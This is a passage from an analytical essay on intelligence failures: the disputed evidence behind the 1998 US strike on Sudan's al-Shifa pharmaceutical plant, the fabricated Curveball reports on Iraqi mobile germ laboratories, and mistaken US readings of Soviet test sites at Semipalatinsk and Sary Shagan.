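President Bill Clinton announced that the United States had hit a "chemical weapons-related facility". The next day the State Department called the factory government-controlled and said it was confident that the factory was producing chemical weapons agents, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Strikes Afghanistan and Sudan, Claims Sudanese Target CW-Related* (1998). A few days later, intelligence officials told reporters that the soil sample contained EMPTA, a chemical that appears near the end of one method of making the nerve agent VX, and that EMPTA had no other known use.

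Critics asked why the missiles had not released any nerve gas. The Independent's *US strives to justify air strike on Sudan attack on factory* reported Washington's answer that the plant made a precursor, or ingredient, of VX and not VX itself. An intelligence official had also spoken of a precursor on the day of the strike, so this was not quite a change of story, but it was a much narrower claim than the State Department's.

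Officials also had to admit they hadn't known the factory made medicines. It was reportedly the largest of six pharmaceutical plants in Khartoum and supplied 50 to 60% of the country's needs, including drugs for malaria and tuberculosis. Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, who worked on the National Security Council staff at the time, gave the fullest official defence of the strike in The New York Review of Books in December 2001. They wrote that the CIA had known about the medicines, but the information never reached the cabinet or Samuel Berger, the national security adviser. Making medicines would not have ruled out weapons work, but the people choosing the target should have known what else they would destroy.

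### One sample, one laboratory

Official accounts differ on where the soil came from. A US intelligence official said an agent had secretly obtained it from the plant's property, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. William Cohen, the defence secretary in 1998, placed it "outside" the facility in *William S. Cohen Statement To 911 Commission* (2004). The 9/11 Commission wrote only that it came from the vicinity of the plant. The location matters because a chemical found in a factory's drain probably came from the factory, whereas one found outside might have come from a passing lorry or another site.

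A single operative collected the soil. Benjamin and Simon argue that a spy carrying a bag of soil out of Sudan cannot be expected to prove that nobody tampered with it. They are right that intelligence agencies cannot work to the standards of a criminal court, but a sample without a proper chain of custody is no more reliable because one was hard to keep.

Only one laboratory analysed the soil. Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, wrote that samples from other suspicious sites in Sudan did not contain EMPTA. These negative results suggest that the laboratory was not finding the chemical in every Sudanese sample. But testing more sites also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the agency had tested ten clean sites, with a 2% chance of a false positive at each, the chance of at least one would have been about 18%. The real number of sites and the error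 rate are not public. A second laboratory could have caught a mistake in the analysis, but only a second, separately collected sample could have guarded against contamination or tampering on the way to the laboratory.

The timing of the analysis is also hard to reconcile with the high level of EMPTA that the CIA is said to have found. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reported that the agency had supposedly collected the soil two months before the attack and analysed it a month after collection. A European laboratory later added EMPTA to Sudanese soil and could recover less than 2% after five days. If the chemical kept disappearing at that rate for 30 days, less than one part in ten billion of the original amount would remain. Cold storage might have slowed the breakdown, but officials released almost nothing about how the agency handled the sample.

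Experts also disputed that EMPTA could only mean VX. A spokesperson for the OPCW, the chemical weapons treaty body, said that EMPTA had legitimate commercial uses, according to Democracy Now!'s *Empta*. A chemist at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, told the Los Angeles Times that such chemicals were used in pesticides and herbicides, as the World Socialist Web Site (1998) noted. However, nobody seems to have identified a commercial product that contained EMPTA. Pillar's position is probably the fairest. He accepted that the chemical could conceivably exist for other reasons, but thought none of them plausible at that spot in Sudan.

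Even if the finding was correct, it could not show that the factory made EMPTA. Pillar wrote that the intelligence did not establish what part, if any, al-Shifa had played in a VX programme. The plant might have produced, stored or occasionally passed on the chemical. But on the day of the strike, the intelligence official had told reporters that the government knew "with high confidence" that the plant produced a VX precursor.

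### The links to bin Laden and Iraq

Officials linked bin Laden to al-Shifa through the Military Industrial Corporation, a Sudanese state body. They said that he had given it money and that they believed the factory was part of it. The factory's listed owner was Salah Idris, a Sudanese-born businessman with Saudi citizenship. Benjamin and Simon reasonably point out that nobody should have expected bin Laden's name to be on the deed. But without it, the government was relying on two uncertain links, one between bin Laden and the corporation and the other between the corporation and the factory. Within weeks officials were calling his financial connection "indirect", according to The Irish Times' *The etiquette of killing Osama bin Laden*, and Cohen used the same word in 2004.

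The suspected link to Iraq rested partly on chemistry, since Iraq was the only country known to make VX using EMPTA. David Kay, a former UN weapons inspector, thought that Iraq might have helped build the factory, because Sudan was unlikely to have mastered VX alone. This argument depends on the soil result, so it cannot corroborate that result. Officials also cited contacts between the factory and Iraqi weapons scientists. But the factory had an innocent reason to deal with Iraqis, because it supplied medicine to Iraq under a UN relief programme. Smyth's *Silent Struggle* mentions reports that Iraqi technicians often visited a different, more heavily guarded factory in Khartoum.

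Cohen added that human sources had identified al-Shifa as a weapons-related site and that surface-to-air missiles had protected it while it was being built. A British engineer who worked there as a manager until 1996 said the factory was not secret or heavily guarded and was unsuited to making chemical weapons. He had direct access to the building during construction, but he left before the factory opened in 1997 and could not know what happened there afterwards.

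In 2001 Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, gave some support to the wider suspicion when he testified at the trial of the embassy bombers. He said that in 1993 or early 1994 he had visited a building in Hilat Koko, a district a few miles from al-Shifa, where colleagues told him that al-Qaeda was helping the Sudanese government make chemical weapons. Although al-Fadl had been inside al-Qaeda, he knew about the weapons and their purpose only from what others told him. He had also fled after taking secret commissions from one of bin Laden's businesses, and he testified under a plea agreement.

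Benjamin and Simon acknowledge that, given al-Fadl's story, the United States may have hit the wrong place. They conclude that both Hilat Koko and al-Shifa were probably involved, because of the EMPTA found at al-Shifa. The disputed sample is therefore the only reason to extend al-Fadl's story to al-Shifa, which he didn't mention and which had not yet opened when he visited Hilat Koko. His testimony is better evidence that al-Qaeda wanted chemical weapons than that al-Shifa made them.

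### Doubts inside the government

Two days before the embassy bombings, the staff of Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wrote that bin Laden "almost certainly has access to VX produced at a plant in Sudan". So officials did not invent the suspicion after the strike to justify it. But according to the 9/11 Commission, senior State Department officials thought they had reached a similar view independently, when they were probably relying on the same report as Clarke's staff. If so, their agreement did not corroborate the claim.

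On 11 August Mary McCarthy, the National Security Council's senior director for intelligence programmes, warned Berger that they would need "much better intelligence on this facility" before seriously considering any options. She called the link to bin Laden "rather uncertain". Janet Reno, the attorney general, had the most doubts of the president's senior advisers. She worried about attacking two Muslim countries at once, and later recalled feeling that the "premise kept shifting". Clinton took another Sudanese target, a tannery thought to belong to bin Laden, off the list because he saw little point in killing uninvolved people there.

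A month after the strike, the New York Times reported that several senior officials at the State Department and the CIA thought the evidence too weak to justify destroying the factory (The Acronym Institute, 1998). The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb first, ask questions later?* discusses the fuller reconstruction that the newspaper published in 1999. Analysts in the State Department's intelligence bureau had told their chief, Phyllis Oakley, that the CIA's evidence was inadequate. She asked them to check whether they had missed anything, and they found nothing more. Her aides agreed that the case linking the factory to chemical weapons or to bin Laden was weak.

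McCarthy's view seems to have changed. In an April 2000 memorandum, she and Clarke told Berger that on balance they thought the CIA's claim was valid, according to a note in the 9/11 Commission's report. A former sceptic's support is some evidence for the claim, but Clarke had pressed for action against bin Laden from the start, and the memorandum was a review by insiders. In 2004 Clinton, Berger, Clarke and the CIA director, George Tenet, still cited the soil sample in defending the judgement. The commission wrote, "No independent evidence has emerged to corroborate the CIA's assessment."

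### The owner's tests

Idris hired Thomas Tullius, the head of Boston University's chemistry department, to investigate the ruins. *No evidence of chemical weapons at Sudan factory targeted by US* (McLaughlin, 1999) reports that the study used samples from 13 places, including a septic tank that had survived the missiles. European laboratories tested for EMPTA and EMPA, the substance EMPTA breaks down into. Testing for EMPA made sense because it probably lasts for years. British scientists had found a similar residue of the nerve agent sarin in soil from a Kurdish village in Iraq four years after an attack. None of the al-Shifa samples contained either chemical.

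In a 2002 exchange in The New York Review of Books, the academic Eric Reeves criticised Benjamin and Simon for leaving this study out of their article. Benjamin replied that the man who paid for it was suing the United States, that Tullius had never been to the site, and that the findings were unpublished. He added that firefighters' hoses and seasonal rain had washed the ruins for months before anyone took samples.

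These objections are fair, although the intact septic tank partly answers the last one. The negative results are moderate evidence against regular production of EMPTA at the factory, because regular production should have left residue in the drains. They are much weaker evidence on whether the CIA's soil contained EMPTA, since that soil apparently came from outside the factory and nobody else has tested it.

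The Treasury froze Idris's assets after the bombing and released them in 1999 after he sued. Many people took this as an admission that the United States had hit the wrong target. Officials said that defending the freeze would have forced them to reveal secret intelligence in court. A government might give up such a case because its evidence was weak or because it wanted to protect a good source, so the release is only slight evidence against the original claim.

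### The cost of waiting

Berger defended the decision in October 1998, writing that, given what officials knew, failing to act "would have been the height of irresponsibility" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2005). He later told the commission that he had thought about what might happen if they spared the factory and someone released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had already released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and bin Laden had reportedly spoken of wanting a "Hiroshima" with at least 10,000 casualties.

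This is a serious argument, because a small chance of a very large attack can justify action on evidence that would not convince a court. But it is a case for acting under uncertainty, whereas officials had told the public they were confident. It also leaves out the harm a mistaken strike would do. The al-Shifa strike killed a guard and destroyed much of Sudan's supply of medicine, which the United States did not replace. Werner Daum, Germany's ambassador in Khartoum at the time, later called tens of thousands of resulting deaths a "reasonable guess", though nobody has counted them.

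Officials may also have had more time than Berger's argument suggests. If the reported dates are right, the CIA had its laboratory result about a month before the strike, long enough at least to ask another laboratory to repeat the test. The immediate deadline was 20 August, when the CIA expected bin Laden and other terrorist leaders to meet in Afghanistan. Striking al-Shifa on the same day preserved surprise, but it also meant that officials had to judge the evidence on the factory by then. Speaking about military strikes in general at the commission's hearing in 2004, Cohen said that information from a single source was usually "not good enough", according to CNN (2004).

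Some Republicans wondered whether Clinton ordered the strike to distract from his affair with Monica Lewinsky, about which he had testified to a grand jury three days earlier. His aides all said they had considered only national security, and the commission found no reason to doubt them. The aides had an interest in saying this, but Clarke's staff had written their note about VX before the embassy bombings created any occasion for a strike.

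### No outside investigation

Political pressure probably mattered more after the missiles landed. Before the strike, officials could have dropped al-Shifa from the target list with little political harm to themselves, as Clinton did with the tannery. Afterwards, they would have had to admit that the United States had destroyed a medicine factory for nothing. Their later expressions of confidence are therefore weaker evidence than McCarthy's warning, which she wrote while the decision was still open.

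Sudan let journalists walk through the ruins and asked the United Nations to investigate. The White House first said it would consider cooperating with a UN inquiry, but in September it rejected former president Jimmy Carter's call for one. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States also refused to let an independent laboratory analyse the soil. Sudan had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the treaty's inspectors had no standing right to visit. Sudan's invitation was only weak evidence of innocence, like the Soviet offer of visits in 1990.

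Protecting the operative was a good reason to keep the sample secret at first, but a much weaker one once officials had told the world about the soil and where it came from. If any was left, they could have let another laboratory test a portion, as Britain did after the Salisbury poisoning. The test need not have revealed who collected the soil.

The missiles had destroyed the best place to look for better evidence. A proper search of the intact factory's equipment, chemical stocks and drains could have strongly supported either side. The courts dismissed Idris's lawsuit on the ground that the decision to strike was a political question, so they never ruled on whether the factory had made weapons.

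Officials dropped the claims that al-Shifa made finished nerve gas and that bin Laden had a direct financial link to the factory. The narrower claim, that weapons work at the factory left EMPTA in the soil, is unresolved. No one has confirmed it in more than 25 years, and the owner's tests make it less likely, but no one outside the US government has been able to examine the sample it rests on.

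## Curveball and Iraq's alleged mobile laboratories

American officials' main evidence that Iraq was making germ weapons in trucks came from Curveball, an Iraqi in Germany. They had tested the soil from al-Shifa themselves, but no American questioned Curveball until March 2004, a year after the invasion that his story had helped to justify. The story was false. Investigators had full access to Iraq's files and factories after the invasion, and several inquiries traced how the story had reached Washington, so the record shows in unusual detail what people knew about Curveball at each step and what they told the next person.

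### The asylum seeker

In November 1999 a chemical engineer in his late twenties flew to Munich on a tourist visa and asked for asylum. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) notes that CBS News later identified him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, a 2005 Los Angeles Times investigation that drew on interviews with about 30 intelligence officials, reports that he first told immigration officers he had embezzled government money and faced prison at home. At the refugee centre he changed his story, saying he had led a team that fitted out trucks to brew biological agents, and he named six sites where Iraq might be hiding them.

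Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, questioned Curveball from January 2000 to September 2001 with the help of chemists and biologists. He gave dimensions and temperature ranges and named more than a dozen colleagues. He also helped build a scale model of Djerf al Nadaf, a group of warehouses near Baghdad where he said he had helped assemble a truck in 1997.

Curveball's story fitted what Western experts already suspected. A United Nations inspector had speculated in 1992 that Iraq might be making germ agents in vehicles, and in 1994 UN teams stopped some ice cream trucks in Baghdad but found only ice cream. A year later Iraq admitted that it had made about 30,000 litres of biological agents before the 1991 Gulf War, though it denied ever having mobile plants. Analysts had good reason to take Curveball seriously, but an exile who wanted a visa could also have worked out which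 story would interest his hosts, so the fit was weak evidence that he was telling the truth.

Five senior BND officials told the Los Angeles Times in 2005 that Curveball had never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them. They said he had visited only Djerf al Nadaf and knew of the other sites secondhand. They also said he could not name the microbes the trucks were for, and had merely heard rumours of a 1998 accident that supposedly killed 12 technicians. But by then everyone who had handled the case had a reason to blame someone else. In May 2000 the BND had let an American doctor take Curveball's blood to check his claim that he had been present at the accident. The test would have had little point if he had only reported rumours, so he probably claimed more about the accident than the Germans later remembered.

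### Translation and rewording

The BND would not let the Americans interview Curveball, saying that he spoke no English and hated Americans. It usually questioned him in Arabic through a translator, with some English and later some German mixed in, and wrote its summaries in German. A team from the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in Munich translated these into English and wrote its own summaries. The DIA's human intelligence office then passed 95 reports to the CIA's centre for weapons analysis (WINPAC).

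Nobody in this chain checked who Curveball was. Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) officials told the WMD Commission that their office was only a "conduit" and that analysts were responsible for deciding whether to believe him. The commission's *Case Study* calls this a major failure, because an analyst can judge whether a story is consistent and technically plausible but not whether the person telling it was there. The DIA's *CURVEBALL Background* (2005), a memo from its director, confirms that the agency never had direct contact with him.

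Parts of Curveball's account changed as it passed from German to British intelligence. He had described trucks that made a liquid slurry unsuitable for bombs or warheads. The BND left this out of its reports to London, according to the head of a British inquiry, and British intelligence assumed that the trucks could produce weapons-grade material such as anthrax spores.

The American wording also grew stronger, although Curveball provided nothing new after September 2001. In December 2000 US agencies wrote that credible reporting from a single source "suggests" that Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm this. By October 2001 WINPAC was writing that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. In September 2002 George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production units. The National Intelligence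 Estimate of October 2002, a joint judgement by all the agencies, expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. It attributed the mobile plants to multiple sources and described Curveball as "credible". The word apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but most readers would have taken it as a judgement of his reliability.

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the UN Security Council about an "eyewitness" who had been at the site of the fatal accident. That month President George W. Bush said that "first-hand witnesses" had described at least seven mobile factories, although Curveball claimed to have seen only one.

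### False corroboration

Powell also told the council that other sources had corroborated the eyewitness. These three sources had each provided a single report on mobile facilities, compared with about a hundred from Curveball.

One of the three other sources was also an asylum seeker, who withdrew his story in October 2003. The second came from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The CIA and a foreign service had judged him a fabricator, and in May 2002 the DIA issued a notice to that effect. But the DIA did not recall his report or attach the warning to it. Analysts were using the report again by July, and it went into the October 2002 estimate and then into Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two of the meetings at which Powell's team checked the speech, but did not realise that the same man was one of its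 sources. The third source had reported fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. The Los Angeles Times calls all three frauds, while the WMD Commission says only that they "proved problematic" and leaves the details about the third in its classified report.

On 20 December 2002, an aide to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, wrote a summary of the case for Curveball that listed "Confirmation/replication of the described design by U.S. contractors (it works)". Leitenberg (2006), in *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity*, tried to find out what the contractors had done. Apparently they had only made drawings. They do not seem to have built a mock-up or produced any agent, or even a harmless substitute for one. Leitenberg also concluded that the artists had worked mainly from the CIA's and the contractor's own ideas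 of what equipment such a truck would need, although a former CIA official told the Los Angeles Times that the drawings came from Curveball's descriptions. If Leitenberg is right, the drawings that Powell showed the Security Council as pictures of what Iraq had were based mainly on American experts' assumptions.

Even a working replica would have been weak evidence, because a trained chemical engineer could invent a feasible design. Curveball's correct description of some buildings, also on the aide's list, was weak for a similar reason. Anyone who had worked in the area would know those buildings, not just a real participant.

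The Germans and Americans also reassured each other. BND officials said their American colleagues had repeatedly told them that three or four other sources supported Curveball. The BND officer in charge of the case watched Powell's speech and assumed that the Americans must have much more evidence from satellites and special forces. Tyler Drumheller, who ran CIA operations in Europe, heard serious doubts about Curveball in the autumn of 2002. He thought they were "no big deal" because he too assumed there was other evidence, and he told the commission he could not imagine that Curveball was "it".

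### Warnings before the speech

The American doctor who drew Curveball's blood in May 2000 posed as a German and did not speak. He noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, contrary to what the BND had said. The blood test was inconclusive. Early in 2001 the BND complained that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not find him. In April 2002 British intelligence told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of Curveball's reporting because of its technical detail, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

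Satellite photographs provided a more specific warning. Curveball had said that trucks drove in and out of the warehouse at Djerf al Nadaf, but pictures from 1997 showed a wall across their path. Two foreign intelligence services had pointed this out in 2001. WINPAC's analysts set the problem aside and speculated that the wall was a temporary structure built to deceive American satellites. That was possible, but analysts could use the same kind of explanation to dismiss almost any photograph that contradicted a source.

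Drumheller asked a BND representative in Washington for access to Curveball in the autumn of 2002. He recalled the man replying over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and probably a fabricator. According to Prados, Tenet later wrote that the representative denied calling Curveball a fabricator and said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify. Even this milder warning should have been enough to change the estimate, given how much of the estimate depended on Curveball.

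On 19 December 2002 Margaret Henoch, who worked under Drumheller, argued with WINPAC's chief analyst on the subject at a meeting that McLaughlin's aide had called. Henoch pointed out that nobody had vetted Curveball, that his stories had improved over time, and that he had become less helpful once he had permission to stay in Germany. The analyst replied that Curveball was detailed and accurate, and that she had confirmed many of his details on the internet. "That's where he got it too," Henoch answered, according to someone who was there. The aide sided with the analyst and wrote the favourable summary the next day.

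In late January, the CIA's Berlin station advised giving "the most serious consideration" to whether to use information that nobody could verify on such an important topic. On 4 February, the day before the speech, the American who had met Curveball described his own doubts in an email. His superior replied that the war would happen regardless of what Curveball had said, and that "the Powers That Be" probably did not care much whether Curveball knew what he was talking about.

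None of this reached Powell, who had spent days at CIA headquarters removing doubtful claims from the speech. Drumheller says he warned McLaughlin in person and Tenet by telephone. Both men denied it, and the WMD Commission could not fully reconcile the accounts, though it was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form. The commission found that criticism of Curveball became milder as it moved up the hierarchy and when people put it in writing. Claims about Iraq's weapons also lost their qualifications on the way up, which strengthened the case that the doubts about Curveball should have tempered.

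### From germ weapons to chemical weapons

Curveball's story also affected judgements about Iraq's chemical weapons, which he had hardly mentioned. Before the October 2002 estimate, US agencies thought Iraq had 10 to 100 metric tons of chemical agents and had not restarted large-scale production. The estimate raised the figure to 100 to 500 tons and stated that production had resumed.

The main evidence was satellite images of a type of tanker truck that Iraq had used to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts saw the trucks at ammunition depots and inferred that they were there for chemical weapons. They took the number of trucks to mean that the army already had such weapons in the field, and concluded that Iraq must have been making more within the past year. Both conclusions depended on the trucks being there for chemical weapons, which was wrong. After the war, imagery analysts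 reassessed one of the most suspicious sites and found ordinary maintenance and supply work. Part of the apparent increase in activity may have come from American satellites photographing the sites more often.

Some chemical weapons analysts had doubted that Iraq had large stockpiles, but the reports of hidden germ trucks helped to change their minds. "Much of the CW confidence was built on the BW confidence," one told the commission, using the abbreviations for chemical and biological warfare. This reasoning is legitimate up to a point, since a government that secretly makes one forbidden weapon is more likely to be making another. But the doubt has to carry over as well:

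P(chemical) = P(chemical | germ) × P(germ) + P(chemical | no germ) × P(no germ)

Suppose an analyst thinks a chemical programme is 90% likely if the mobile laboratories exist and 40% likely if they do not. Treating the laboratories as a fact gives an estimate of 90%. Giving Curveball an even chance of being right lowers it to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 65%. The chemical analysts had no good way to make this correction, because the biological analysts had not told them how much depended on Curveball. CIA staff did not share their operational messages about his behaviour with analysts at other agencies.

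### What investigators found

UN inspectors searched Djerf al Nadaf three days after Powell's speech. They took samples from the floor, walls and a discarded shower basin and found no trace of germ agents. The negative samples were only moderate evidence against an accident that had supposedly happened more than four years earlier. The building was much stronger evidence, because it had no garage doors where Curveball had said trucks entered, and the wall in the photographs was solid and six feet high. On 7 March, about two weeks before the invasion began, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that searches had found no evidence of mobile biological plants.

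That spring, coalition forces found two trailers that some officials took for the missing laboratories. Curveball looked at photographs and said that some parts resembled those he had installed. On 28 May the CIA and DIA published a paper calling the trailers germ weapons plants. According to Leitenberg, the DIA had received a draft report the day before in which its own experts said the trailers were for making hydrogen. *Results of Direct CIA Contact with BND Source "Curveball"*, a CIA memo written after the agency finally interviewed him, acknowledges that the judgement on the trailers rested largely on their resemblance to the plants he had described. The trailers therefore seemed to confirm his story only because analysts had used it to identify them. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making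 hydrogen.

The group found no evidence of any mobile biological weapons programme. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and probably the last of its bulk agent by 1992. One of its teams found Curveball's personnel file in a Baghdad storeroom. He had come last in his engineering class and had been a trainee, not a project manager. His employers had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said his work on the trucks began. Travel records showed that he was abroad at the time of the accident. The men he had named as the trucks' designers had never heard of him.

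When a CIA officer questioned him in March 2004, Curveball could not explain the wall and suggested that the photograph was a fake. The agency withdrew his reports that May. He may have built his story around something real, because in 1995 Iraqi officials had considered putting seed-handling machinery on trucks. The CIA memo did not rule out coaching, but investigators found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress or anyone else had coached him. The claim counts as inflated because the trucks he described did not exist.

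### What vetting would have required

According to the *Case Study*, an officer should confirm that a new source had the access he claims, test his reliability and motives, and make sure that no hostile service controls him. Before the war, nobody could have read Curveball's personnel file or visited his former managers without Iraq's cooperation. The agencies can fairly be excused for not making those checks, but by the end of 2001 someone in the CIA, the DIA or the BND could have learned about his first asylum story, the German benefits he stood to gain, his good English and the wall.

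The detail in Curveball's reports deserved less weight because his wish for asylum gave him a reason to supply it, and he became less helpful after he got asylum. This motive did not prove that he was lying, since many honest defectors also need asylum. One BND analyst said it would have been easier to suspect him of lying if he had claimed to be an expert on biological weapons. Pasechnik's modesty about his programme's results also made him slightly more credible, but British officers had questioned him in person and inspectors had been able to visit the institute he ran. Curveball's case shows that modesty is weak evidence of honesty without such checks.

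An officer who could not meet these requirements could still have passed the reports on honestly by noting that the agencies had one unvetted source, that no American had questioned him, and that photographs contradicted him on an important point.

### Poor tradecraft or political pressure

The WMD Commission found no sign of political pressure on the analysts' judgements and blamed the failure on poor "tradecraft", the methods of intelligence work. The analysts denied being pressured, and a separate inquiry by the CIA's own ombudsman reached the same conclusion. Two other facts give this view some support. The agencies first raised their estimate of Iraq's germ weapons in 2000, before Bush took office, and the British and German services, which did not answer to him, were also reluctant to disown Curveball.

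Critics doubt that the absence of direct orders rules out political pressure. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued that the change between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate suggests, without proving, that policymakers' views had begun to unduly influence the agencies. The National Security Archive states its case in the title of *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*. On this view, the White House's demand for a public case against Iraq put enough pressure on analysts that it did not need to tell them what to write.

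The commission's evidence supports part of this argument. In May 2002 the White House asked for a public paper on Iraq's weapons, before the agencies had written the classified estimate that would normally be its basis. When officials later brought the two documents into line, they dropped qualifications such as "we assess" from the estimate's main findings. Congress had also asked for the estimate within three weeks, although estimates usually take months. One senior intelligence officer described a "climate" in which analysts increasingly believed that war was inevitable. The analysts' denials are good evidence that nobody threatened them, but people are poor witnesses to how such a climate affects their own judgement.

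The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Poor vetting explains how Curveball's story entered intelligence reporting, which would have happened under any president, but not why the wording became so much stronger after he had stopped talking. The September 2001 attacks made officials less willing to tolerate the risk, and the approach of war made a firm answer useful and left little time to question it. Bush and Powell then claimed more than the agencies' sources justified, though the CIA had cleared Powell's speech.

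Pressure inside the CIA also continued after the invasion. A WINPAC analyst who had believed Curveball went to Baghdad, learned that he had been wrong, and argued for a correction late in 2003. His office director accused him of "making waves", and he had to leave WINPAC. CIA managers hesitated to withdraw the story partly because they worried about how it would look to their leadership and the White House. By March 2005, ten months after the agency had recalled Curveball's reports, WINPAC had still not published a new assessment of Iraq's biological weapons.

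## Soviet beam weapons and Iraqi aluminium tubes

Unlike Curveball's trucks, the aluminium tubes that most US agencies called compelling evidence of an Iraqi nuclear programme were real. American laboratories had samples, but those agencies misjudged what the tubes were for. US Air Force intelligence had made a similar mistake in the 1970s with satellite images of a Soviet test site. Neither claim depended mainly on an informant; analysts could see the equipment and had to infer its purpose.

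### The test site near Semipalatinsk

Major General George Keegan, who headed US Air Force intelligence until January 1977, believed that the Soviet Union was developing a particle-beam weapon at a site about 35 miles south of Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Such a weapon would destroy missile warheads in flight with a beam of protons or other particles travelling at close to the speed of light. Keegan had been trying to convince the CIA since 1975 and went public after he retired. Clarence Robinson's *Article on Soviet Beam Weapons* (1977) set out the case in the trade magazine Aviation Week. Some officials told Robinson that the Soviets could have a prototype in 1978 and a working weapon by 1980.

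No such weapon appeared. After the Soviet Union collapsed, visitors toured the site in September 1992 and learned that it was a test centre for nuclear rocket engines, which heat hydrogen in a reactor and expel it to produce thrust. Pike (1992), in *The Death-Beam Gap*, gave the real explanation for each of Keegan's clues.

| What Americans detected | Keegan's reading | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
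| A building 700 feet long | Hall for a particle accelerator | Hall for testing three reactors |
| Underground steel spheres, about 18 metres across | Chambers for capturing the energy of nuclear explosions | Liquid hydrogen tanks |
| Tank cars of liquid hydrogen | Supplies for creating a vacuum in the beam tubes | Rocket propellant |
| Rings of sensors around the building | Instruments for tracking the beam | Radiation monitors |
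| Large hydrogen flames | By-product of beam tests | Exhaust from reactor tests |

Pike was a critic of space weapons, but other sources support his account. The CIA's *The Soviet Space Nuclear Power Program* (1991) dates the first near-full-scale tests of nuclear rocket fuel to 1975, and American satellites began detecting tests at the site that November. NTI's *Baykal-1 (Baikal) Research Reactor Complex* also describes the complex as a place for testing parts of nuclear rocket engines. But Pike acknowledged that the tests Americans reported in 1976 do not match the dates the Soviets later gave.

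The detection of hydrogen at the site was weak evidence for Keegan's theory, although it looked like the result of a fair test. He and his advisers had correctly predicted that the site would have to release hydrogen and that early-warning satellites would detect it. But a nuclear rocket releases hydrogen too, so the detection was about equally likely under either theory.

His team also tried to rule out other explanations. Physicists and the CIA's nuclear panel suggested about 20, including a test site for commercial reactors, which was close to the truth. An official told Robinson that the Air Force had disproved each of them, "at least to USAF satisfaction". Even if it had, elimination works only when the correct explanation is among those considered, and Pike found no sign that anyone had proposed the correct one, a nuclear rocket. The omission was understandable because the United States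 had abandoned its own nuclear rocket, the Soviets had never announced one, and they scheduled their tests for times when American imaging satellites could not see the site.

### Doubts about the beam

Keegan presented his evidence to the CIA's panel over three days. According to Robinson's sources, the panel found no technical errors and agreed that the Soviets were working hard on the necessary technologies, but it would not accept his conclusion about Semipalatinsk. A panel of the Air Force's own scientific advisers rejected nearly all of his team's ideas. President Jimmy Carter and his defence secretary, Harold Brown, publicly denied that there had been a breakthrough. The Pentagon called the possibility "remote", according to The New York Times' *Soviet Breakthrough Is Reported in Work on an Anti-Missile Beam* (1977).

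One of the CIA panel's concerns was that the weapon needed about seven difficult technologies, and the Soviets would have had to perfect all of them without American intelligence noticing. Even if each step was likely, completing all seven was much less likely. Daniel Graham, a former head of the DIA, made the same point about Keegan's chain of worst-case assumptions. One of them might be right, he said, but "something that depends on a whole group of them never is".

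Keegan's team answered the objections one at a time. Some physicists doubted, for example, that anyone could weld steel that thick strongly enough to contain a nuclear explosion, and officials then discovered that the Soviets had a suitable welding process. This was a good answer, but it showed only that the Soviets might be able to build an explosion chamber, not that the spheres at Semipalatinsk were explosion chambers.

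Some of Keegan's supporters treated the experts' doubts as a symptom of the problem. An Aviation Week editorial blamed a "conspiracy of skepticism and silence" and compared the doubters to Vannevar Bush, the American science administrator who had dismissed intercontinental missiles as impossible. Bush had been wrong, but his error could be cited in support of any unlikely weapon. Several of the doubters had worked on Seesaw, a failed American attempt to build a particle-beam weapon. Keegan's side thought this had made them unwilling to believe that the Soviets could succeed, but it had also given them unusually relevant experience.

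Keegan's claim was inflated, but he was not wrong about everything. Pike mentions suggestions that the Soviets also used reactors at Semipalatinsk for laser research. Pike calls the affair one of the major intelligence failures of the Cold War. That is a little harsh on the CIA and the Pentagon's leaders, who had rejected the claim, but he writes that the uproar gave the Carter administration the political impetus to expand American work on beam weapons. The rumour also reached the Soviet Union, where young scientists reportedly hoped to work on "Keegan's beam" at Semipalatinsk and were disappointed to learn that it did not exist.

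### Lasers at Sary Shagan

About two years after Keegan went public, his supporters were citing evidence from a different place, the Sary Shagan missile defence test site in Kazakhstan. *Laser Weapons and Particle Beams*, a column on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, quotes an unnamed defence official who said that new intelligence on the site "pretty well vindicates George". In the mid-1980s the Pentagon's public booklet *Soviet Military Power* stated that the Soviets already had ground-based lasers that "could be used to interfere with US satellites", and that Sary Shagan had some ability to attack them. This time the CIA held a similar view of Soviet lasers, according to *Soviets Take Lead in Space Lasers*, a press article in its files.

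American scientists and congressmen visited the laser facility in July 1989. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured arms control, had arranged the trip with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Cochran, Paine and von Hippel (1989), in *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym*, reported that the facility was for research on laser radar, which measures the distance to a target by bouncing light off it. It had 19 ruby lasers of five watts each and one carbon dioxide laser of 20 kilowatts. The computer used punched cards. The staff could track aircraft that carried special reflectors up to 60 or 70 kilometres away, but had never managed to track a satellite continuously.

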